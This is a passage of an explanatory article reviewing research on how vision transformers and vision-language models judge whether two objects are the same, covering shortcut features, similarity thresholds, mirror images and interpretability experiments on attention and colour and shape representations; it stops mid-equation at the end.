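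The models can learn to do without it. Shahgir and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model to match squiggles, using 1,000 pairs of images. It scored 98.7 per cent on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.4 per cent on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. On the most complex mazes, it scored 63 per cent. This resembles the transfer from squiggles in the 2023 experiment, but the task is easier because the model can pick the most similar of four options without needing a threshold for how similar two shapes must be to count as "same".

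*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that vision-language models do worse, relative to people, at judging line lengths and circle sizes than at recognising objects. The squiggle-trained CLIP transformer had similar trouble with straight lines and rectangles.

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between one and nine labelled examples from each SVRT problem. All five did worse than people, and four were no better than chance on problems with six objects. The researchers suspect that the difficulty was in keeping many objects apart rather than in comparing them. But they pooled the results from all 23 problems, so the results do not show how well the models handled the same-different ones.

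Stronger models have since done well on a form of relational match-to-sample. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, a model sees two example images that share a made-up name and a pattern, such as small-large-small. It then chooses which of two further images should have the same name. One repeats the pattern with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the examples in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43 per cent. With step-by-step reasoning, those figures rose to 83 and 100 per cent.

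These figures measure preference rather than accuracy, because either choice is a reasonable use of the made-up name. A model with a low score may still be able to recognise the relation. High scores are more informative, because the chosen image contains new shapes and, where possible, new colours and sizes.

The researchers also varied each object's colour and size slightly without changing its category, so a small red circle remained small and red. At the highest level of variation, the share of relational choices fell from about 75 to 50 per cent in one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, but only from about 100 to 92 per cent in a larger one. The smaller model may have been comparing exact colours and sizes, or the variation may have made its classification of each object less certain. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

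## What the models compare: colour, texture, shape and degree of similarity

The CLIP transformer transferred the same-different judgement to many new kinds of image, but it also made systematic errors, which help to show what it compares. It might use a shortcut that compares only part of each object, such as its colour or one small patch. Or it might make a tolerant comparison, which covers the whole object and works for any two objects but also classifies very similar ones as "same". A shortcut fails whenever the feature it relies on is missing or misleading, even if the objects otherwise look nothing alike, whereas a tolerant comparison fails only when the objects are alike overall.

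### Removing colour and texture

In 2023, Tartaglini and colleagues used three versions of their coloured, textured shapes: the originals, grey versions that kept the texture, and "masked" versions filled with one flat grey. The table gives percentage accuracy on new objects after training on the coloured originals.

| Network | Starting weights | Coloured | Grey with texture | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
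| ViT-B/16 | Random | 92.9 | 66.2 | 62.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 100 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 100 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 82.6 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 94.4 | 90.1 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 98.1 | 96.2 | 90.8 |

The transformer trained from scratch lost about 27 points when colour was removed, so it must have relied heavily on colour. ResNet-50 trained from scratch lost almost nothing, but the pretrained versions did worse on masked shapes.

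The CLIP transformer's 98.2 per cent suggests that it can compare outlines, although it could have seen all 16 of the set's outlines in training. Photographs filled in with flat grey are a harder test because they have many unfamiliar outlines. The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes scored 77.7 per cent on these silhouettes, compared with 100 per cent on the ordinary photographs. After training on masked shapes, it scored 97.8 per cent on the silhouettes.

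### Setting the features against each other

Removing a feature shows whether a network can do without it, but not which feature the network relies on when one matches and another differs. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues built eight test sets, one for each combination of matching and differing colour, texture and shape. In one set, for example, the two objects have the same colour and texture but different shapes. The researchers measured how often a network answered "same" on each set of 6,400 images.

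The training pairs matched in all three features or in none, so several rules fitted the training data equally well. The six mixed sets show which of these rules a network learned.

Each of the first four rows of the table shows the results expected from a network that follows one rule perfectly, and the fourth row uses the intended rule. The remaining rows show measured results. All figures are percentages of "same" answers, and the column headings name the features that match.

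| Rule or network | None | Shape | Texture | Texture, shape | Colour | Colour, shape | Colour, texture | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Texture only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All three must match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ViT from scratch, coloured shapes | 15 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 86 | 87 | 96 | 97 |
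| ImageNet ViT, coloured shapes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 34 | 81 | 82 | 100 |
| CLIP ViT, coloured shapes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 41 | 89 | 100 |
| CLIP ViT, grey shapes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 59 | 100 |
| CLIP ViT, masked shapes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 47 | 2 | 100 |
| CLIP ResNet, coloured shapes | 4 | 11 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 47 | 100 |
| CLIP ResNet, masked shapes | 4 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 92 | 7 | 100 |

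The transformer trained from scratch takes a shortcut by following the colour rule closely. It answered "same" to at most 17 per cent of pairs whose colours differed and at least 86 per cent of pairs whose colours matched. Shape made almost no difference to its answers.

The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes does not fit any of the single-feature rules. It classified as "same" only 12 per cent of pairs that matched in colour alone and 3 per cent that matched in texture alone, but 89 per cent that matched in both. A threshold on overall similarity would produce this kind of pattern. For example, a match in colour might count for 3 points, texture 2 and shape 1, with a total above 4 points needed for "same". Colour and texture total 5, colour and shape 4, and every other mixed pair 3 or less. These invented weights put the mixed sets in roughly the order of the measured percentages,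 but they don't show that the network adds up points. Some of the intermediate percentages may also come from the images, since two "different" colours or textures can still be fairly close.

The results on masked shapes also suggest that overall similarity matters. All of these shapes are the same grey, so a "different" pair differs only in outline. The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes labelled nearly all of these pairs correctly, yet it labelled as "same" 89 per cent of the coloured pairs that differ only in outline. A rule that ignored outline would fail on both kinds of pair. Perhaps shared colour and texture outweigh a difference in outline when they are distinctive, but not when every object is plain grey.

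Training on masked shapes lowered that figure from 89 per cent to 2 per cent. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the CLIP transformer learns to compare shape only when its training images have no other features to compare. Even then, it did not rely on shape alone, because it answered "same" to just 4 per cent of pairs that matched only in shape. The CLIP ResNet relied on shape alone, or nearly so, answering "same" to at least 90 per cent of pairs with matching shapes and at most 7 per cent of the rest.

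Every object in masked training is grey, so "the outlines match" and "the objects match in every respect" give the same labels, and either is a reasonable rule to learn. ResNet learned something close to the first rule. The transformer came nearer to the second, even though its fine-tuning images contained no differences in colour or texture. This is evidence that the transformer compares whole objects, though not strictly, because it still classified as "same" 47 per cent of pairs that differed only in texture.

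More recent studies also find that surface features strongly influence the models. Unlike people, the twin network that Kellman and colleagues tested in 2025 learned best when it could ignore shape. In vision-language models, *Matching Object or Relation?* identifies an early circuit that organises images by their objects' surface features and a competing later one that organises them by abstract relation. So a model influenced by surface features may still compute relations.

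### Training on random noise

A network can compare coloured shapes using any of several features. Tartaglini and colleagues tried to remove these alternatives by fine-tuning CLIP models on 64-pixel-wide squares of random noise. The squares in a "same" pair were exact copies, while those in a "different" pair had unrelated pixels. In principle, a network that learned to compare all the pixels should also succeed on the four main kinds of object, because "same" objects of those kinds are also pixel copies.

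| Network | New noise | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.3 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61.2 | 59.3 |

The transformer transferred very well to textured shapes and photographs but was at chance on squiggles, probably because it compared only a small region of each object, such as two neighbouring pixels in the same corner. If each pixel had 256 equally likely values, two unrelated squares would match at a given pair of pixels once in 65,536 times. Comparing more of the square would barely improve accuracy, so training does little to encourage it.

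The same check works on most textured objects because a small region of one usually differs from the matching region of another. Squiggles are mostly blank, so the chosen region is often white in both even when their outlines differ. A network has to combine information from a larger area to tell squiggles apart.

The network could not have learned the noise task from a coarse summary such as average brightness, because averaging 4,096 random pixels gives nearly the same value for every square. It must have compared some of the detail. Tartaglini and colleagues offer local comparison as a probable explanation but did not test it directly. One direct test would be to replace most of one square, leaving a small region intact, and check whether the network still outputs "same".

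If the explanation is right, this network uses a shortcut even though it compares objects it has never seen. It also scored 97 per cent on photographs, so success on a very different kind of image does not prove that a network compares whole objects.

### A threshold for similarity

The transformer trained on squiggles seems to use more of each object. One of the Puebla and Bowers families that it classified almost perfectly was Scrambled, in which one polygon consists of the other's pieces in displaced positions. A network that encoded only a list of an object's parts should have trouble with these pairs. The transformer's few errors were mostly slightly scrambled pairs that it classified as "same".

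In four other families, it answered "same" for at least 99.95 per cent of the images, although half the pairs are different. The table shows the average score it gave to the answer "same".

| Family | Score for "same" pairs | Score for "different" pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected circles | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Rectangles | 3.82 | 3.45 | 0.37 |
| Straight lines | 3.81 | 3.61 | 0.20 |
| Connected squares | 3.73 | 3.76 | −0.03 |

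In every family except connected squares, identical pairs scored higher on average than different pairs. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the transformer makes a "fuzzy" comparison, in which it classifies two objects as "same" when their similarity passes a threshold learned from squiggles.

To test this, they used the fine-tuned transformer to turn images of 1,000 single objects from each family into vectors, then calculated the average cosine similarity between different objects of the same family. The five families with the highest averages were the four in the table and Lines, and the transformer did poorly or imperfectly on all of them. It did almost perfectly on every family with a lower average except Arrows. The trouble with Arrows may be perceptual, since some arrows overlap or lie closer together than any squiggles in training, and telling them apart depends on which way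 the heads point.

A small example shows how a threshold can work for one family and fail for another. These similarity values are invented:

| Family | Three "same" pairs | Three "different" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Rectangles | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.90 |

For the squiggles, any threshold between 0.50 and 0.95 gives perfect accuracy, so training does not favour one value in that range over another. Suppose training produces a threshold of 0.70. All six rectangle pairs are above it, so the network classifies every pair as "same" and its accuracy is 50 per cent. The similarities are still informative, because the "same" pair has the higher similarity in eight of the nine possible pairings of a "same" and a "different" rectangle pair, which gives an AUC of about 0.89. Raising the threshold to 0.945 would correct two of the three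 errors.

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the real network's results, though, because its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was only slightly above chance for rectangles and straight lines. The scores for "same" and "different" pairs must therefore overlap much more than in the example, so the measure of similarity is itself too coarse for these objects. Puebla and Bowers found a similar problem in CNNs and relation networks. Even the best threshold for each new family, which they calculated after training, separated the two classes poorly.

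The result for straight lines also depends on what "same" means. Two lines of different lengths at the same angle differ only in size. The CLIP transformers could match rendered objects seen from different viewpoints, which requires some tolerance for changes in apparent size. A network with that tolerance might classify such lines as the same object. Rectangles are better evidence for a threshold because changing only a rectangle's width or height also changes its proportions, sometimes very slightly.

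The link between similarity and failure suggests that the transformer compares the two objects and tolerates small differences, rather than relying on a shortcut based on drawing style. It judged coloured outlines and filled polygons almost perfectly, although they look less like the training squiggles than thin straight lines do, and it failed when the two objects were hard to tell apart. However, the similarities were measured on images of single objects, so they do not show how the network compares two objects in one image.

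### The bias towards answering "same"

Nearly all of the squiggle-trained transformer's errors were "same" answers to pairs of different objects. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it may have a stronger concept of "same" than of "different", as some researchers have proposed for animals, and may answer "same" when uncertain.

A similarity threshold can explain the bias without separate concepts of "same" and "different". In these flat images, two "same" objects are exact copies, so their similarity should nearly always pass the threshold. The remaining errors are pairs of different objects that are similar enough to pass too. The rendered objects would be a better test, because two views of one object have different pixels and their similarity could fall below the threshold.

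A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same squiggles more often made the opposite error on coloured shapes and photographs, answering "different" when the objects were identical. Its representation of an object may change too much when the object moves, or its threshold for answering "same" may be too strict for those images.

### Mirror images

Lines, connected squares and connected circles, three of the five families with the most similar objects, pair an object with its mirror image. The transformer might have failed on them because it ignores reflection. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by making new "different" pairs from squiggles, characters and photographs, each showing an object beside a copy flipped left to right. They left out the coloured shapes because many are symmetrical.

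| Objects | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, mirrored pairs | All answers that were "same", mirrored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Characters | 97.7 | 51.6 | 98.4 |
| Photographs | 96.7 | 51.8 | 98.2 |

Half the pairs in the mirrored test were still identical, so the figures imply that the transformer answered "same" to about 97 per cent of mirrored characters, 96 per cent of mirrored photographs and 46 per cent of mirrored squiggles. A few of these errors are hard to avoid because some characters and objects are nearly symmetrical, but symmetry can't account for rates this high.

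Flipping an object rarely affects the answer for characters and photographs, but the transformer distinguished more than half of the squiggles from their mirror images. Tartaglini and colleagues' description of the comparison as invariant to reflection is therefore too strong for squiggles. Training on squiggles may have made the transformer sensitive to orientation in squiggles but not in other objects.

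They suggest flipped images in pretraining as one possible cause, but this probably doesn't apply to CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, states that random square crops were the only image alteration in training.

CLIP could still have learned from its captions to ignore reflection. Its training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and other captions in the batch. A caption such as "a photo of a dog" fits the dog whichever way it faces, so encoding the direction often does little to improve the match. Consistent with this, *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) found that flipping an image from left to right changed the output of a related CLIP transformer very little, even though that model had no same-different training.

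The symmetry of ordinary objects may also contribute. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024) studied CNNs trained to recognise objects, many of which have matching left and right halves. After training, flipping an image flipped the pattern of activity in the middle layers. Later units that pooled activity across the whole image then responded similarly to both versions. It is not yet known whether the same process occurs in vision transformers.

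*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021) found that VGG-16, a CNN, represented left-right mirror images as more alike than up-down ones after training on object recognition, as people and monkeys do. The effect grew through the layers and did not appear in a network with random weights.

If the CLIP transformer has the same tendency, it should do better on connected circles than on the other two mirrored families, because connected circles swap top and bottom while Lines and connected squares swap left and right. The results fit this prediction. The transformer's AUC was well above chance for connected circles, at chance for connected squares and below chance for Lines.

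Newer models can also lose left-right information, although the evidence concerns where objects are rather than which way they face. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reversed the codes for each patch's horizontal position without changing any pixels. The models then answered 84 to 93 per cent of left-right questions as if the image had been flipped. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer for an image and its mirror image 46 per cent of the time, usually "left".

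Ignoring reflection can't fully explain the transformer's result for Lines. A network that treated an object and its mirror image as identical would give both kinds of pair the same scores on average, and its AUC would be 0.5. The transformer's AUC was lower, so it tended to score the mirrored pairs as more alike than the exact copies. Every image in the Lines set uses the same basic figure at different sizes and orientations, and Tartaglini and colleagues note that a perceptual error with this figure could affect the whole set.

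## Inside the transformer: how object representations form

Test scores and errors are only indirect evidence of what a network compares. In 2024, Lepori and colleagues examined vision transformers they had fine-tuned on the same-different task. They measured where each attention head drew information from, then edited the internal states to see whether the answer changed. In the most successful networks, patches of the same object exchange information in the early layers (the perceptual stage), and later layers compare the objects (the relational stage).

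### Images built for the analysis

In these images, any of the 16 shapes can appear in any of the 16 colours. The researchers needed this independence to test whether a network stores shape and colour separately.

Every object is aligned to the grid of patches. For ViT-B/16, each object is about 28 pixels wide and fits inside a block of four patches, so every token belongs either to a single object or to the white background. Without alignment, an object would cover a different number of patches in each image, making it much harder to decide which tokens to measure or edit. Alignment also makes it possible to apply methods for analysing language models to images, since those methods usually assume that each token is a meaningful unit, such as a word.

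Alignment could make two copies of an object produce identical patches. The researchers reduced this problem by shifting each object randomly within its block, in addition to the colour noise that gives every object its own pixels. They redrew the noise for every image, so transferring "red" from one image to another can work only if the network represents many different pixel patterns as the same colour.

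### Measuring where attention goes

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Lepori and colleagues gave every head a score between 0 and 1, as follows:

1. Run the network on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images and record the head's attention weights.
2. For each object in an image, calculate the share of its tokens' attention that goes to patches outside the object, leaving out the classification token.
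3. Take the larger of the two objects' shares as the head's score for that image.
4. Average the scores over the 1,000 images.

If 30 per cent of one object's attention and 50 per cent of the other's goes outside that object, the head scores 0.5 on that image. Heads with scores near 0 are "local" and those with scores near 1 are "global". Because step 3 takes the larger share, a head counts as local only if most of each object's attention stays within that object. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would score about 0.98, since an object's four patches are 2 per cent of the image. Local heads are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

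In the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads dominate the second. For each layer, the researchers also recorded the largest share of attention that any head directed within an object, to the other object, and to the background. These shares peak at layers 3, 6, and 10 respectively, counting from 0.

The network trained on relational match-to-sample (RMTS) has an extra step, and its attention peaks in the order that the task suggests. Attention within objects again peaks at layer 3, and attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 5. Attention between the pairs peaks next, followed by attention to the background.

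One attention head in layer 1 links the patches within each object from left to right, while others in that layer link them in other directions. A head in layer 5 connects all four patches of an object with one another, and a head in layer 6 connects the patches of one object with those of the other. These heads come from a random selection that the researchers examined on a single image, so they illustrate the sequence but add little evidence for it.

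The last step is harder to interpret. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object tokens goes to blank background patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network uses some of these patches as registers, or spare tokens that hold intermediate results. But an object token's attention determines what that token takes in, so it can't show whether the blank patches have received anything from the objects. Also, attention weights must sum to one, so a head might put them on blank patches only because there is no useful information left to gather.

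### Which networks show the two stages

The researchers repeated the analysis on networks pretrained in other ways, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the two tasks and on the photorealistic rendered objects, which none of the networks saw in training.

| Pretraining | Two stages | Same-different | RMTS | Rendered objects |
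|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | Yes, less cleanly | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | Loosely | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| DINO | No | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | No | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| None | No | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

In a CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches, within-object and within-pair attention peak at the same layers as in ViT-B/16. In DINOv2, every kind of attention spikes at layer 0, perhaps because the researchers had to adapt its position codes from 518-pixel images to 224-pixel ones. Apart from that spike, within-object attention peaks at layer 3, but the RMTS comparisons come later than in CLIP, with within-pair attention peaking at layer 8 and between-pair attention in the final layer. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout. The network trained from scratch on the same-different task has almost no local heads.

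A network can do well on these tasks without the two stages. MAE lacks them and still scored 93.4 per cent on RMTS, more than the ImageNet network. However, all 256 objects could appear in training, so these scores do not rule out the networks having memorised some pairs.

The two stages also do not guarantee a correct judgement. On the rendered objects, DINOv2's attention still moves from within objects to between them, though its accuracy is no better than guessing. The attention pattern shows which tokens exchange information, but not what that information is or whether it helps the comparison.

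### Finding colour and shape with distributed alignment search

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the early layers form a disentangled representation, in which an object's colour can change without affecting its shape. They used interchange interventions. In each one, they ran the network on a source image and saved its internal states. They then ran it on a base image and replaced part of an object's state with the matching part from the source. If that part encodes colour, the network should answer as if the object had changed colour.

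The hard part is finding where the colour is. Each token in ViT-B/16 is a vector of 768 numbers, and colour may be spread across all of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by learning a rotation R and a mask m. The rotation describes the vector along new axes, and the mask has a 1 for each axis to swap and a 0 for each axis to keep. If b is the base token's vector and s is the source token's, the edited vector is

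b′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ Rs + (1 − m) ⊙ Rb)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Rᵀ turns the result back to the original axes.

Suppose a token had only two numbers, with colour encoded by their sum and shape by their difference. The base token (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source token (1, 5) has sum 6 and difference −4. Replacing only the base's colour with the source's gives a token with sum 6 and difference 2, which is (4, 2). Copying either of the source's two numbers directly would also change the shape.

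The network's weights stay fixed during this search. Training adjusts only R and m, so that as many swaps as possible change the answer in the predicted way. The mask's values start between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1. A small penalty discourages selecting more axes than necessary. The researchers repeated the search for each property at each layer, using 2,000 pairs of images, and tested the result on pairs built from the network's test images.

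In ViT-B/16, an object has four tokens, which all share one rotation and mask. During the search, the researchers shuffled the source object's tokens, so the top-right corner of the base object might receive information from the source's bottom-left corner. This condition is harder to meet for shape than for colour, because every token has to carry information about the whole outline, whereas each quarter of a red object is red.

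### One colour swap from start to finish

In an invented example, the base image contains an orange star and a brown star. The correct answer is "different" because the colours differ. The source image contains a brown cross and a green cross, so its correct answer is also "different".

The researchers run the network on the source image and save the brown cross's four tokens at, for example, layer 3. They then run the base image up to that layer, replace the colour part of the orange star's tokens with the colour part of the saved tokens, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the swap transfers only colour, the network now represents two brown stars and should output "same". If it also transfers shape, the network represents a brown cross and a brown star, and the output should stay "different".

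The source image has the same label as the base image because DAS might otherwise succeed by finding a part of the state that carries the network's judgement rather than the object's colour. In this example, copying the judgement would leave the answer as "different", so the swap would fail. If the source image had contained two brown crosses, copying its "same" judgement would have produced the predicted answer without transferring any colour.

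The same principle applies to swaps meant to change the answer from "same" to "different". The base image might contain two orange stars and the source image two brown crosses, so both images are labelled "same". Giving one star the crosses' colour should change the answer to "different", whereas copying the source's judgement would leave it as "same".

### Where the swaps succeed and where they stop

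In the CLIP transformer, colour and shape swaps both succeeded in the early layers, on the same-different task and on RMTS. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other networks generally separated the two properties less well. At least in CLIP and DINOv2, the early layers represent each object's colour and shape in a way that lets each be changed independently, and the later layers use both to reach the answer.

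From layer 5 onwards, swaps in the CLIP transformer did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. A swap that has no effect never produces the predicted answer, so the success rate can fall well below 50 per cent. Success probably declines because information about the objects has already moved elsewhere. Attention to the other object peaks at layer 6 in the same-different task but rises steadily before that, so part of the comparison may be complete by layer 5. Changing an object's colour after the network has compared it would not affect the answer.

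DAS is trained to change the network's answer, so it might find an edit that pushes the network towards "same" whatever the source image contains. Critics have argued that the method can be too flexible. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by taking the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image. In the example above, the orange star would receive green from the green cross and still differ from the brown star, so the answer should remain "different".

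This control did not produce the predicted answers more often than chance. It can succeed when the swap is meant to turn "same" into "different", because both source objects then have the new colour and either one works. But it should fail when the swap is meant to turn "different" into "same", because only the correct object then supplies the matching colour. The contrast with the ordinary swaps shows that their success depended on the content taken from the source object.

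On RMTS, the scores stay near 50 per cent in deep layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the intervention may be copying the source image's final label, though the scores might also mean that some colour and shape information is still in use there. They make a source image by changing the colour or shape of one object in the base image, then transfer the new property to an object in the other pair. If the changed object belonged to a matching pair, the change breaks the match and reverses the source image's final label. Copying that label would then give the predicted answer without transferring colour or shape.

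Copying the label gives the right answer in about half of the cases. Both pairs match in 25 per cent of the images, so changing either pair reverses the label. Only one pair matches in another 50 per cent, and the researchers choose an object from that pair half the time, which adds another 25 per cent. A deep layer that carried only the final judgement would therefore score about 50 per cent, so that score is not evidence that the layer still carries colour or shape.

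### Object binding in pretrained transformers

The two-stage results come from fine-tuned networks and mostly from simple objects on a white background. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether transformers group patches into objects in ordinary photographs after pretraining alone. Psychologists call this grouping object binding. It is especially relevant to "same" images, because a network that grouped patches purely by appearance would merge two identical objects and have nothing left to compare.

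The researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to one object. The probe takes the patches' token vectors x and y and calculates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Like an attention score, this formula multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. A linear probe, which adds separate scores for the two patches, did much worse.

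The probe reached 90.2 per cent on the Large version of DINOv2, while always answering "different objects" would have scored 72.6. On other Large-size transformers, it scored 84.2 per cent with ImageNet pretraining, 82.9 with CLIP and 76.3 with MAE. MAE's low score suggests that the transformer architecture alone does not produce a strong binding signal.

The signal also changed with depth. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, its middle layers separated the individual objects, and its later layers increasingly grouped all the cars.

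DINOv2 appears to use this information. In middle layers, the probe's scores correlated only modestly with attention weights (about 0.16 to 0.20). When the researchers shuffled the binding part of the tokens among patches, a measure of how well the network could separate individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. They did not test visual reasoning, so these results don't show that same-different judgements depend on this information.

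### How far the binding signal reaches

Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe can score well without grouping whole objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe joined two patches of the same object at different distances. In DINOv3, the average probability it gave that such a pair belonged together was 0.74 when the patches were less than three apart, and between 0.50 and 0.58 in most cases when they were at least 15 apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for those covering 64 or more.

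This limit should have little effect on the networks that Lepori and colleagues studied, because the objects in their images cover at most four patches, but it would matter more for images with large objects. Singal also found that the probe wrongly joined patches from different objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when the objects belonged to the same class. That is a more serious concern here, since two "same" objects are even more alike than two members of a class.

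In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) removed category and relative position as cues. They compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, and balanced the distances and directions between the patches. Without training a probe, they measured how similar the token vectors were and, separately, how well the attention heads' own computations distinguished the objects. They chose the heads on one set of photographs and tested them on another.

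The table sets their AUC scores, for Base-size networks, beside the accuracy of Li and colleagues' probe on Large-size ones.

| Pretraining | Trained probe, accuracy (per cent) | Token similarity, AUC | Best attention measure, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 84.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Token similarity separates the objects only slightly better than chance in every network, but some attention heads separate them well. MAE is the weakest of the four networks in the probe's test and the strongest in this one. The columns are not directly comparable because the tests differ in several ways, including the size of the networks. Still, MAE evidently has heads that can keep similar objects apart, so its weak probe result does not show that it lacks binding altogether.

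In these heads, patches of the same object attend to a common place. Sabri and colleagues averaged the positions each patch attends to, weighted by attention, and called the result the patch's address. In DINOv2, addresses distinguished two parts of the same person from parts of two different people with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for the token vectors. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a photograph, each zebra had its own address. Moving one zebra moved its address and left the other's almost unchanged.

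The zebra image is the closest to a "same" image, and it qualifies the finding that identical objects merge in later layers, because the heads that kept the zebras apart were in layer 10 of 12. Editing the part of a patch's query that sets its address also redirected one head's attention from one person to another. But later heads still attended more to the original person, so the edit changed what that head attended to without changing which object the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

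### What the early layers use to group patches

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated how transformers form these groups. They trained probes on images of two identical blobs, where colour, texture and shape can't reveal which patches belong together. They broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating each patch or by rearranging the patches of each object. The probes usually did better on intact blobs, so the grouping depends partly on continuous outlines. But they were still far above chance on the scrambled blobs, which suggests that closeness and similarity also contribute.

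To find the heads responsible, the researchers slid one patch of a blob's border out of line and measured how much attention the neighbouring border patches gave it. In some heads, this attention peaked when the outline joined up and was much weaker when the same patch was rotated. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, where attention within objects also peaks in the CLIP transformer. Disabling the five most sensitive heads in layers before the probed one often reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones.

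Heads of this kind appeared in every transformer tested, including DINO and MAE, which do not show the two-stage sequence. Some early grouping of patches therefore seems common among pretrained transformers, even those that mix local and global processing.

### Keeping each object's colour with its shape

A network also needs to know which features belong to the same object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this with information theory. If O lists the objects in a scene, each defined by its combination of features, and Z is the network's representation, the binding information is

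I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects beforehand and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain a red square and a blue circle or a red circle and a blue square. The uncertainty is one bit. A list of the features present removes none of it, because both scenes contain red, blue, a square and a circle.

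Huang and colleagues found that the patch tokens together hold almost all the binding information, while the classification token holds less than half. That share can still be useful. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's output for a whole image to detect, for example, a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres, and their accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with up to 35 objects.

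The two-object task does not require this kind of binding. An image of two matching objects contains one colour and one shape, while a "different" image contains two colours, two shapes or both. A network could therefore answer correctly by counting colours and shapes. The colour swaps on this task are also consistent with counting, since replacing orange with brown leaves only one colour in the image.

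The method does not work on RMTS. If one pair is two red circles and the other is two blue squares, the answer is "same". Replacing one of the squares with a red circle changes the answer to "different", although the image still contains red, blue, circles and squares. The CLIP transformer's score of 98.3 per cent on RMTS, and the successful colour and shape swaps there, are therefore better evidence that it represents separate objects.

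## Inside the transformer: how objects are compared

In the CLIP transformer that Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned, the early layers encode each object's colour and shape, and the later layers use these codes to decide whether the objects match. The later layers could hold something like a list of matching codes for the 16 colours and 16 shapes used in training, or they could perform a comparison that works on any two codes. To find out which, the researchers gave the network codes that none of its training objects had produced.

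### Replacing both objects' codes

The experiment edits the parts of the internal state that distributed alignment search (DAS) had identified as carrying colour or shape. The earlier swaps changed one object at a time, but here the researchers overwrote both objects, because a new code in one would not match the ordinary code in the other.

Suppose an image contains a red star and a blue star, so the correct answer is "different". The researchers run the network up to a chosen layer, write the same new vector into the colour part of both stars' tokens, and run the remaining layers. If the comparison works on any vector, the network should now answer "same". For the opposite test, they start with two red stars and give them unequal vectors, which should change the answer to "different".

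In the notation used for DAS, where R is the rotation and m the mask, the tokens b₁ and b₂ of the two objects become

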